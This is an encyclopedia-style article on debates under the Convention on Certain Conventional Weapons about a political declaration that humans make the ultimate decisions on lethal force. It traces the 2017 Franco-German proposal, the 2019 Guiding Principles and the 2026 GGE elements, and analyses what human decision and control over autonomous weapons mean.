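# Political declarations on human control over lethal force under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

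## The convention, autonomous weapons and political declarations

A political declaration on human control over lethal force is a proposed text in which states would announce, without legally binding themselves, that humans make the ultimate decisions on the use of lethal force. France and Germany proposed the idea to other governments in 2017, and governments still disagree about whether to adopt such a text. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The instrument could therefore be a treaty or a declaration.

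### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a 1980 treaty, in force since 1983, on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its main text is a framework of general provisions on scope and membership, and the rules on particular weapons are in five separate protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. In 2026 the CCW had 128 members, called High Contracting Parties.

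The protocol on blinding lasers, which the parties adopted in 1995, is a good example of a CCW rule. It prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and states that join it also promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone. The ban does not cover a laser rangefinder that happens to injure a soldier's eyes, though its users must take feasible precautions against that effect. The rule is narrow because it defines the banned weapon by what it was designed to do and does not ban related technology.

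The parties to the convention create new protocols. They meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference to examine how the convention is working and decide on new work. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017, does the detailed drafting on autonomous weapons. Every party may take part, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains, and so may states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental groups. The GGE cannot make law. It reports to the parties, who set out what it must produce and by when in a paragraph called its mandate.

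From 2023 the GGE's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled. This wording allows either a protocol or a political text, such as a declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same paragraphs. They did so for 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, on successive drafts by the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. According to his summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the agreed elements characterise the weapons, affirm that existing law applies to them, require human judgement and control, and set out measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

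CCW bodies decide by consensus, without voting, so a single formal objection blocks a decision. In 2021 the GGE met three times but could not agree on how to reflect its discussions, so the report went out with a summary by the chair attached. Consensus can also fail over a single word. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of a session on 3 September, the chair explained why he had removed a paragraph from the draft. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it implies treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

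Consensus therefore broadens support for a text but limits its content to what the most reluctant government will accept. Russia, China and the United Kingdom all welcomed the GGE's report, which gives it more weight than a text written by a like-minded group. But Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In the speech welcoming the report, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

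### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews points out that the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control is not a LAWS. These systems often use artificial intelligence but do not need it, since a sensor and a stored description of the target can be enough.

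Governments took more than a decade to agree on a more exact definition. It appears in paragraph 25 of the GGE's final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) gives the core of the definition as one or more weapons that can operate together to identify, select and engage (attack) a target with force, without human intervention. A group of drones acting together can therefore count as one system, as can a single missile.

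The report is dated 4 September 2026, though Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that delegates finished early the next day. The chair had proposed that they "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps a meeting formally within its last day. He also called paragraph 25 a *working* characterisation. Turkey stressed that it is descriptive and leaves future understandings open, so later negotiators may change it.

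Before the adoption, In den Bosch read out how the group understood two of its phrases. His remarks come from an automated United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, so their general sense is more reliable than the exact words.

The first phrase, "is capable of", governs the whole characterisation, so a system is judged by what it can do rather than by its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered proposals in those terms and did not adopt them. An air-defence gun that its crew normally fires by hand comes within paragraph 25 if it also has a mode in which it finds, selects and shoots at aircraft by itself, however rarely the crew uses that mode. Under the blinding-laser protocol, by contrast, the maker's purpose decides whether a weapon is covered.

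This characterisation is wide, but it does not make the systems it covers illegal; other paragraphs set out the prohibitions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that when the GGE argued over the characterisation in September 2025, France wanted it to stay wide, and several delegations stressed that including a system does not prohibit it.

The second phrase, "specific group of targets", concerns how much a human has to settle in advance before a weapon stops being autonomous in the relevant sense. In an earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group had provisionally agreed that a weapon stays inside the characterisation even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The final paragraph keeps that idea but limits it. On the chair's account, a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding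 on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. With a category of targets, the system itself selects which objects in the category to attack.

Suppose an officer sees six tanks on a reconnaissance image and sends munitions against those six. The officer has determined the group, so by implication the munitions fall outside the characterisation for that attack. If the officer instead orders the munitions to destroy any tank of a certain type within twenty kilometres, they fall within it. The distinction is harder to apply in the field because formations split up and mix with other traffic, and a weapon that has to find the same six tanks an hour later is doing a fair amount of selecting.

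Views differ on how strong the agreed wording is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, praised the July draft of paragraph 25 as "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and urged states not to narrow it. After the final night, Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had "substantially diluted" the text in its last hours, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The word "lethal" has also been in dispute for ten years. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States have insisted on it because it appears in the GGE's mandate.

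### The law that already applies

Existing law already covers the weapons that a declaration on human control would address. The GGE agreed in its first report, in 2017, that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. Three IHL rules govern attacks.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A patrol that sees a gunman and a shepherd on the same hillside may fire only at the gunman.
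- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive beside the military gain. A commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof.
- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians. If an arms depot stands beside a market and will still be there at midnight, the strike should wait for midnight.

All of these depend on circumstances that can change between a weapon's launch and its impact. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target while soldiers are aboard but not once it returns to purely civilian use, when a weapon launched earlier may still strike it. For this reason the ICRC wanted to limit the targets of LAWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Earlier versions of the chair's text contained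 that restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

That draft prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The ICRC regards this as applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to a new weapon.

States do not all have the same duties, however. The fullest written version of the three rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Turkey and some other states have not joined. Just before the GGE adopted its report, Turkey stated for the record that it read "must" in several paragraphs as referring only to obligations each state already has. It added that its acceptance did not mean it recognised those paragraphs as settled customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have joined. Anyone drafting a declaration will face the same concern, since a government may refuse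 to restate a rule for fear of seeming to accept it.

### Declarations and protocols

A political declaration is a text in which states announce shared principles or commitments without intending to create legal obligations. That intention distinguishes it from a legally binding protocol, since a sentence on human control could appear in either almost unchanged. This is partly why delegations argued over the word "shall".

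A political declaration has been one of several options in the GGE for years. The group's 2018 report listed four proposals: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of human-machine interaction and existing law, and no new legal measures. According to Digital Watch's summary, the declaration would have set out principles, including that humans must control the use of force and remain accountable for it, with some provision for transparency and technology review. The chair's summary of the 2020 sessions added that these options did not necessarily exclude one another, meaning that states could issue a declaration and also negotiate a protocol.

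| | Political declaration | CCW protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody in law; states that endorse it make a political commitment | The CCW parties that consent to the protocol |
| Consent | Endorsement, for instance by a public statement or by joining a consensus | Formal notice to the UN Secretary-General, usually after approval at home |
| Entry into force | None in the legal sense; it takes effect when states issue or endorse it | Six months after the twentieth state gives notice of its consent |
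| Remedies | Criticism and diplomatic pressure | Legal responsibility of the state that breaks it, plus the same criticism and pressure |

The last row makes the protocol look slightly stronger than it would be. The CCW has no inspectors, no general enforcement mechanism and no formal process for resolving doubts about a party's compliance. A state that broke a protocol on autonomous weapons would be breaking the law, which most governments take seriously, but the convention would give other states few means of proving it.

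The set of elements of September 2026 is a non-binding experts' report that lists what a treaty or a political declaration might contain. France reminded the other delegations during the final week that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Nor is it a declaration by heads of government or foreign ministers.

The dates that matter most for a declaration are these:

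- 2014: The CCW parties hold their first informal meeting of experts on LAWS.
- 2016: The Fifth Review Conference establishes the GGE.
- 2017: The GGE meets for the first time, and France and Germany propose a political declaration.
- 2019: The parties endorse a set of guiding principles that the GGE had developed.
- 2023: The parties ask the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature.
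- 4 September 2026: The GGE adopts the set of elements by consensus.
- 21 November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference closes with a new mandate for 2027 and 2028.
- 2028: The GGE is due to recommend what legal form the instrument should take.

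## The Franco-German proposal of 2017 and what became of it

France and Germany presented their proposal in November 2017, at the GGE's first meeting. The parties had planned two weeks of talks that year, but the CCW's president cancelled the first week because some governments had not paid their dues. This left 86 governments with five days of talks and little time for the proposal. Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), an account by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

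The Franco-German working paper, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, has the neutral title *For consideration by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that governments submitted nine papers to the meeting. This was the one that proposed a political declaration.

### What the paper proposed

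France and Germany proposed a political declaration, a later code of conduct, transparency and confidence-building measures, and a committee of technical experts.

The central part of the proposal was the declaration, in which states would affirm that humans should make the "ultimate decisions" on the use of lethal force and keep control over the weapons they use. The wording shifted within a year. The GGE's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, attached a summary of the 2018 discussions to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). In paragraph 48 he described the 2017 proposal as affirming that humans should be responsible for "making final decisions with regard to the use of force" and maintaining control over autonomous weapons systems.

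Gill probably did not mean to change the substance. According to Acheson's *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017), France itself had told the 2017 meeting that humans must keep the ability to take the final decision on lethal force. Gill also used the older phrase in paragraph 17, where he recorded the view that commanders must keep a communication link to a weapon, even an intermittent one, so that humans can take "ultimate decisions". Still, anyone drafting a declaration would have to choose between the two words, because "final" suggests the last step before a weapon fires, while "ultimate" can also mean the decision of whoever has the highest authority.

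The code of conduct would have been politically binding, meaning that governments would promise to follow it without making it law. Unlike a declaration, which can stop at a principle, a code has to describe behaviour, such as what an operator must know about a weapon before activating it. The timetable was less clear, because Wareham took the proposal to mean that the CCW should produce both texts in 2018, while Gill placed the code after the declaration.

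Much of the discussion of transparency concerned legal reviews, in which a state checks, before adopting a new weapon, whether its forces could use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. France and Germany supported more openness about them, as did Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland. A government that explains how it tests an autonomous weapon gives its rivals less reason to fear the worst. But states publish few of their reviews, so outsiders can hardly judge their quality. When the GGE returned to the subject in 2018, there was concern that international checks could interfere in national affairs.

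The committee of technical experts would have followed the technology from within the CCW. Acheson (2017) noted in *In pursuit of the unizonk* that Latvia and Poland liked this idea and wanted the experts to report to the GGE. Cuba and Brazil had misgivings about the committee's limited membership. Every CCW party may sit in the GGE, so a smaller body would have left some of them out of the technical discussion. The idea came up again in 2018, when Gill wrote of a "lighthouse function", a technology review that would warn governments of relevant developments.

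### Why France and Germany wanted a declaration

Germany's governing parties had pledged in their coalition agreement to oppose weapons that operate without human control, but France refused a full ban. Germany wanted a common position with France, especially after Donald Trump's election as US president, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*. Germany settled on a declaration as a first step, hoping to satisfy everyone, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticised it for following France's lead.

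France regarded LAWS as a future technology. It counted only weapons with no human supervision at all after activation, and it said it could not consider deploying one without proof that the weapon could comply with IHL. This view was consistent with calling a ban premature, as both governments did at the 2017 meeting. When delegations went through the draft report of that meeting, France wanted to delete two sentences on human-machine interaction, or move them to the chair's summary, because it found them too detailed and too early.

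The main argument for a declaration was that states could agree on one. Switzerland called it a pragmatic and achievable next step that could create momentum for concrete results. States can agree on a principle before they agree on a definition or a list of prohibited weapons, and a military power that would reject a treaty might accept a non-binding text. The European Leadership Network's *Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* also treated the proposal as a possible starting point for a common European position.

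Germany's Greens and Left Party rejected this reasoning. In the Bundestag they called for a binding ban, outside the CCW and without the main military powers if necessary, but a majority voted their proposals down. The government's approach made sense only if the military powers would accept the weaker text, and in November 2017 most of them would not.

### Support and opposition in 2017

Most of the support came from Europe. The European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland backed the proposal, and by the fourth day Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Poland also supported a declaration, though they had different ideas of what it should contain and achieve. Japan called the paper "persuasive and valuable". The support from Japan and Latvia was tentative, since both also belonged to a group of states that wanted no tangible outcome yet. Latvia warned against acting before governments knew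 what they were acting on.

Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted a treaty but could accept a declaration on the way to one. They attached conditions:

- Argentina wanted the declaration to be the starting point for a legally binding instrument.
- Brazil saw a use for it if it helped to produce a definition of the weapons and a commitment to the view that IHL applies to them.
- Chile wanted it to include a commitment to a preventive moratorium.

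Other supporters of a treaty were less willing to accept a political declaration. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, said that a declaration could not substitute for a binding instrument. Panama expected a declaration to leave gaps, and Algeria could not envisage voluntary measures until a treaty was in place. The Nobel Women's Initiative, a campaign group, objected in particular to the code of conduct, which it thought could make research on fully autonomous weapons look legitimate.

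The United States, Russia and China also opposed the declaration. The United States said it did not support one at that time and that it was too early even to define the weapons. Russia rejected any concrete result, including an interim one, and singled out the political declaration. China's position is harder to explain, because it had spoken in favour of a legally binding ban the day before. It complained that delegations were not discussing the same thing, with some talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys. Wareham also counts Israel and the United Kingdom among the strong opponents of politically binding measures.

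Every state that took part in the discussions thought some human control necessary, according to Acheson, and the United Kingdom said that a decision to strike always requires human authority. States disagreed about where the control had to be. The Netherlands was content with meaningful human control "on the wider loop", which includes the planning and the decision to deploy a weapon. Brazil replied that this helps to establish who is responsible, but that a weapon's ability to comply with IHL depends on the "inner loop", where the weapon finds and attacks its target. A general declaration could have covered both positions, so it was easier to sign but less informative.

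Under the consensus rule, any one of the opponents could have stopped the proposal. Gill's draft report of the meeting did not mention it, and Brazil complained about the omission. Gill answered a similar complaint by saying he did not want to refer to specific documents. The GGE agreed only to look in 2018 at possible options for dealing with the weapons, taking into account "past, present and future proposals".

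### The rival mandates of 2018

The GGE met for five days in April 2018 and five in August. In its report, it listed four options, from a treaty to no new legal measures, and did not choose among them.

The agreed text describes the declaration in one sentence, which mentions human control and accountability but not who makes the decisions. The phrases "ultimate decisions" and "final decisions" appear only in the summary that Gill wrote on his own responsibility, so the delegations that adopted the report did not commit themselves to either.

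Some supporters of the declaration treated it as a policy that codes of conduct and confidence-building measures could complete. Others doubted that a non-binding text was enough and accepted it only as an interim step toward a treaty, perhaps a new CCW protocol.

That disagreement was sharpest over the GGE's mandate for 2019. Germany proposed to keep the existing mandate and add the words "with a focus on exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". The wording seems deliberately loose. It mentions neither a declaration nor human control, and a government could have supported it without accepting the 2017 paper. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group should "negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. In 2017 Brazil and Chile had been willing to accept a declaration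 as a first step, but now they asked to go straight to treaty negotiations.

The two mandates were aimed at different outcomes. *Crunch Time* (2019), a survey by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counted two concrete proposals before the group: the political declaration from France and Germany, and the treaty that Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted to negotiate. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States thought it too early for any concrete measure. The GGE took up neither mandate. It recommended another ten days of meetings on the old terms and left out even Germany's modest addition.

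### The Guiding Principles

Delegations found it easier to agree on general principles. The 2018 report contains ten "Possible Guiding Principles", and in 2019 the GGE added one on human-machine interaction, as PAX's *Convergence* (2019) records. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019.

Besides addressing human control, the principles affirm that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. They call for risk assessments during design, for safeguards against hacking, and for states to consider the danger that terrorists might acquire the weapons. They also state that CCW measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

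The principle closest to the Franco-German declaration reads: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The stated reason is that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles contain only part of what France and Germany wanted in their 2017 paper.

| | Franco-German paper, 2017 | Guiding Principles, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Humans make the ultimate decisions on the use of lethal force | Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons systems |
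| Control | Humans keep control over the weapons they use | Weapons operate within a responsible chain of human command and control; human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use |
| Code of conduct | To follow the declaration | None |
| Transparency | Measures to build confidence between states | States determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, with no duty to share the result |
| Technical experts | A committee within the CCW | None |
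| Purpose | A public commitment by states | Guidance for the GGE's further work |

The first row matters most, because a person can be responsible for an attack without having chosen its target. In 2018 the GGE heard about an anti-tank artillery weapon whose crew selects only the target area. The warhead contains two munitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Once the munitions are released, nobody can control them or call off the attack. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

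An officer who orders such a shot is responsible for it, so the weapon can satisfy the principle. Whether the officer also made the ultimate decision to destroy a particular tank depends on what "ultimate" means. A government could therefore endorse all 11 principles without promising that a human will decide on each attack. Elsewhere in the 2018 report, the GGE noted that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation, but only "to the extent possible or feasible".

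The principle that the GGE added in 2019 leaves this gap open. It allows human-machine interaction to take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life, provided that the weapon's use complies with international law. Careful testing and a well-planned launch might be enough to satisfy it.

### The Alliance for Multilateralism

France and Germany presented the principles a second time in a political declaration on LAWS. On 26 September 2019, at the United Nations, foreign ministers from the two countries and dozens of others endorsed the declaration, which had the 11 principles attached. They acted through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative that France and Germany led. Because they acted outside the CCW, no opponent could block the declaration. The CCW parties endorsed the same principles about seven weeks later.

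The ministers of the Alliance for Multilateralism began their text by urging states to consider the challenges of future weapons with autonomous functions. They said that the production, use and transfer of such weapons should be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". State control is a weaker demand than human control, because a government can keep full records of its arsenal and a clear chain of command while the weapons in it select their own targets.

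Campaigners were unimpressed by the relaunch of the principles. Article 36, a British disarmament group, criticised it. In Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Ban Treaty Only Credible Solution* (2019), Mary Wareham described the declaration as another step towards an "inevitable treaty". She added that if the ministers were serious, they should open negotiations on a ban and require meaningful human control over the use of force. The relaunch did give France and Germany the signatures of many foreign ministers, which the 2017 paper never obtained. But the GGE had already accepted the principles by consensus, with Russia and the United States present, so the added commitment was small.

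### The American code of conduct

After 2019 the GGE's discussions turned to a "normative and operational framework", a phrase broad enough to cover a treaty, a declaration or a set of good practices. PAX noted that the chair's draft report of 2019 had the word "development" in brackets because delegations had not agreed that the group should develop such a framework as well as clarify and consider it.

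In their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021), France and Germany tried to specify what such a framework would contain. They built on the 11 principles, reaffirmed that the CCW was the right forum and revived their 2017 proposal for a committee of technical experts.

In December 2021, at the GGE's last session before the Sixth Review Conference, the United States rejected a treaty and called for a non-binding code of conduct, though four years earlier it had opposed even a declaration. Its proposal resembled the second part of the Franco-German paper, but France and Germany had wanted a code that followed from a shared statement on human decisions. The United States had objected in 2017 to any fixed minimum of human control for all weapons. It preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that varies with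 the weapon and the situation. A code based on that standard would have left each government wide discretion over how much human involvement was enough.

The GGE did not adopt the American proposal. France later moved towards the states that wanted a treaty. In a submission to the United Nations, France (2024) accepted that a future instrument could be an additional protocol to the CCW, and again suggested creating a committee of technical experts under the convention.

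## What it means for humans to make the ultimate decision

Almost any government could promise that humans will make the ultimate decisions on the use of lethal force, because each important word in that promise can be read weakly or strongly. Under the weakest reading, an officer who approves a weapon's mission in the morning has kept the promise for everything it attacks that day. Under the strongest, a person must approve each strike just before it happens. Most policymakers and scholars agree that weapons using AI need some human judgement, according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), though it is not always clear what they have agreed on.

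### The words of the phrase

"Ultimate" can mean last in time, as when a machine finds a target and a person approves the strike before the weapon fires. It can also mean highest in authority, just as a minister is the ultimate decision-maker in a department without signing every letter. In that sense, a commander can make the ultimate decision by setting the mission and its limits, even if unaware of the strike when the weapon fires.

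If making the ultimate decision means only having authority over a weapon, there is no obvious minimum level of human control. Deveraux (2026), who wants the US Department of War to adopt a framework for using LAWS, argues that humans always control these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. If that is enough, no weapon could break the commitment, since people design and deploy every weapon. *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (United States, 2016) makes the more moderate point that the relationship between human and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, and the decision to engage a target is only part of it.

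In the 2018 United Nations report, Gill recorded the view that humans need at least an intermittent link to a weapon to take ultimate decisions. This suggests a meaning somewhere between deciding only at launch and approving every strike. The link would be pointless if the ultimate decision were over at launch, but nobody can approve every strike over an intermittent link. The delegations that held this view probably meant that a person should be able to step in and change or end the mission.

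"Decision" is equally broad, because a person can decide on one target, a class of targets or a whole attack. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) described three ways to use autonomous functions. They can help a weapon hit a target the operator has already chosen, give the operator information for choosing one, or select and engage targets the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. The dispute is mainly about this last use. In the American view, a weapon that recognises a programmed category of target and steers itself towards one carries out the intention of the people who fired it, who have not delegated any decision to it. On this view, deciding to attack a class of targets includes deciding to attack every member the weapon finds. However, the commander has not considered the particular target, which may be a vehicle parked beside a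 school.

Treating the whole attack as the unit of decision fits the rule of proportionality, which applies to attacks. However, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, warned that autonomy would encourage governments to interpret "attack" more and more widely. A single human decision could then cover a week of strikes across a province if those strikes counted as one attack.

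"Lethal force" might cover only force that kills people. Several delegations objected in 2018 that a focus on lethality would leave out injuries and damage to protected objects. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) addressed this by including weapons in its characterisation even if their users only injure people or damage objects. A declaration that used the narrow meaning would not require a human decision before a weapon destroyed an empty pumping station, although people might later die for lack of clean water. It would also be awkward to apply, since nobody knows for certain beforehand whether a strike will kill.

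The verb also matters, because "must decide" requires a person to act each time, whereas "should be able to decide" requires only an opportunity, so doing nothing counts as consent. An operator who has a cancel button for every strike but never uses it meets the second requirement, though perhaps without having decided on any strike. Texts on the subject switch between the two wordings with little acknowledgment. In their joint outline of 2021, France and Germany wanted humans to "still be in a position to" take critical decisions over the use of force, while France, in its own paper that year, wanted to ensure that humans always make them.

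### Control, judgement, responsibility and the loop

In 2018, Gill listed the terms under discussion as four verbs, six qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "sufficient", and eight nouns, which could be combined into 192 different phrases. The nouns were decision, control, judgment, responsibility, supervision, validation, participation and involvement. The differences matter in practice because a person can easily have one of these without another.

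Control is the ability to direct, limit and where possible stop a weapon's use of force. A supervisor who watches an automatic gun and could switch it off has control, but if the supervisor leaves it on, nobody has decided on any particular shot. By contrast, an officer who orders an ordinary artillery shell fired onto one bunker has decided on that target but has no control over the shell once it leaves the barrel. This is one reason few participants in the GGE insist on control over the weapon itself at every moment. According to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the ICRC told an online consultation in May 2025 that people need to keep control over a weapon's effects, which does not always require direct physical control.

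Judgement is a person's assessment of whether a use of force is lawful and appropriate. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes an operator who could control every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes it recommends. This operator has control and formally makes a decision, but does not exercise judgement. A commander would exercise judgement without control if they studied a site for a week, weighed the risk to people nearby and then fired a missile that nobody could call back.

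The American paper also argues that taking control away from people can serve their intentions. Its example is an air force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The point is fair, but it does not apply very well to targeting, because practically every pilot always wants to avoid hitting the ground, while a commander's wish to destroy a vehicle depends on who is next to it.

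Governments do not agree on where control ends and judgement begins. At the 2025 consultation, South Africa tied control to the direct operation of the weapon and judgement to the higher-level decision on when, how and under what conditions to use it. Australia counted testing and design limits as control and applied the term "judgement" only to commanders and others in the chain of command. Germany thought control already includes an element of judgement. Article 36 regards control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into the working of a machine, so judgement is of little use without it. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended linking the word "human" to both terms, presumably because "human judgement and control" could be read as allowing control that is not human.

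Responsibility means that somebody has to answer for the use of force. The United States holds that personnel are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose, even without manual control. A commander can therefore be responsible for an attack in which a sensor picked the target. But suppose an operator approves a strike on a correctly identified radar station, and the missile malfunctions and hits a farmhouse. The American commentaries of 2020 note that unintended harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of IHL, so there may be nobody to punish for the deaths even though a human made the decision.

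Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This seems too strong as a description of the law, since commanders are already responsible for shells they cannot steer. It works better as a point about fairness, because it is unfair to blame an officer who could neither foresee nor prevent what a weapon did, even if the regulations name that officer as responsible.

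The phrase "human in the loop" describes a person's position in a process. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition, under which a weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automatic process, and a human "out of the loop" is absent from it. These terms don't describe how well the person understands the situation. An operator can be in the loop and approve every strike by reflex, while a commander who set strict limits an hour earlier may have judged very carefully despite being out of it. DiNapoli suspects that finding a place for people in or on the loop mainly provides comfort. In 2018, some delegations similarly warned against treating the human in the loop as a "silver bullet".

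### The weapons presented in 2018

The GGE heard about four systems in 2018. Three were existing weapons or mine-clearing equipment, and one was a weapon under development. The United States presented two of them, a defence against rockets and mortars and a mine-clearing system, and its paper *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists both slide shows.

The defensive weapon shoots at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. It is highly automated because it has to be fast, but operators oversee it, contribute to its decisions and can intervene. If they have to authorise each burst of fire, their decision comes last in time. If they only watch and can stop the gun, they can make a decision but don't have to. In either case, a human has decided to switch on a system that attacks a known class of objects.

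The United States cites defensive weapons that shoot down incoming projectiles to argue that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate, because a machine can hit these targets faster and more accurately than a gunner. The argument is convincing for these weapons, but speed and accuracy are only part of the reason. A mortar bomb heading for a base is a threat wherever it came from, so once a person has decided to shoot down incoming mortar bombs, there is little left to decide about each one. This holds only if the system can tell a mortar bomb from an aircraft. The American commentaries therefore require the weapon to be reliable enough to direct force at the right objects, and mention warning civilian air traffic as a possible precaution. A declaration that required human approval for every shot could slow the defence of soldiers and civilians under mortar fire.

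The anti-tank artillery munition, which nobody can recall once it is searching for a target, is harder to judge. The last human decision is the order to fire on an area, and the munition's sensors then determine which tank it hits. A human makes the ultimate decision if choosing a class of targets in a defined place is enough, but not if a person must approve each target or at least be able to stop each strike. The United States considers the choice of a class and place sufficient for SMArt 155, an artillery shell that can sense categories of targets and guide its munitions to them.

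One point in the munition's favour is that it searches only about three hectares, which an officer can check beforehand. The presenter also argued that its precision gives it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead, which cannot be recalled either and does not search for a tank at all. A declaration that ruled out this munition but not an ordinary barrage would be hard to justify on humanitarian grounds. That comparison would matter little to someone who objects in principle to a sensor determining which crew dies.

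In the naval system, an uncrewed surface vessel carries underwater vehicles that search for and identify mines autonomously. They send their data to the vessel, which launches a neutraliser that travels to the mine, confirms it is the right object and makes it harmless. An operator on a mothership can abort the mission, but by the GGE's description nobody has to approve the destruction of each mine. The system therefore fails the strictest test, although hardly anyone would want to stop it, since it aims no force at people and may well save sailors' lives. A drafter could permit it by accepting an ability to abort as sufficient, or by limiting the promise to force that may kill or injure people. The second option would also exempt weapons that attack buildings and vehicles, unless the text covered the people who might be inside.

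An underwater vessel under development had sonar, torpedoes and a ship registry. It would compare what it heard with the registry, and hold back or divert its torpedoes if it recognised a civilian ship. Nobody is likely to object to a machine deciding not to attack, but a promise about "decisions on the use of lethal force" could cover that choice too. Drafters might want to say that only humans may decide to use force, but that a machine may refrain from it.

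The four examples leave out what may be the most difficult case, which would be an analyst whose computer proposes targets and who has ten seconds to accept or reject each one. The analyst is in the loop, controls whether the weapon fires and makes the last decision in the sequence. On paper, this is a stronger form of human decision than anything in the mine-clearing system. But while the analyst might read a label and look at a picture in ten seconds, that is too little time to ask who else lives in the house.

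*Meaningful Human Command* (2023) quotes a standard Peter Asaro proposed in 2012, under which a person who verifies targets and starts an attack must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) argues that a person formally in the loop must also be able to understand the system, monitor it and step in. The United States would consider how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the person weighs its assessment properly against other intelligence, and how urgent the decision is. An incoming attack may justify giving an analyst only ten seconds to decide, but a list of houses that will still be there tomorrow does not. Research on how readily people defer to machines makes the analyst's position look even weaker.

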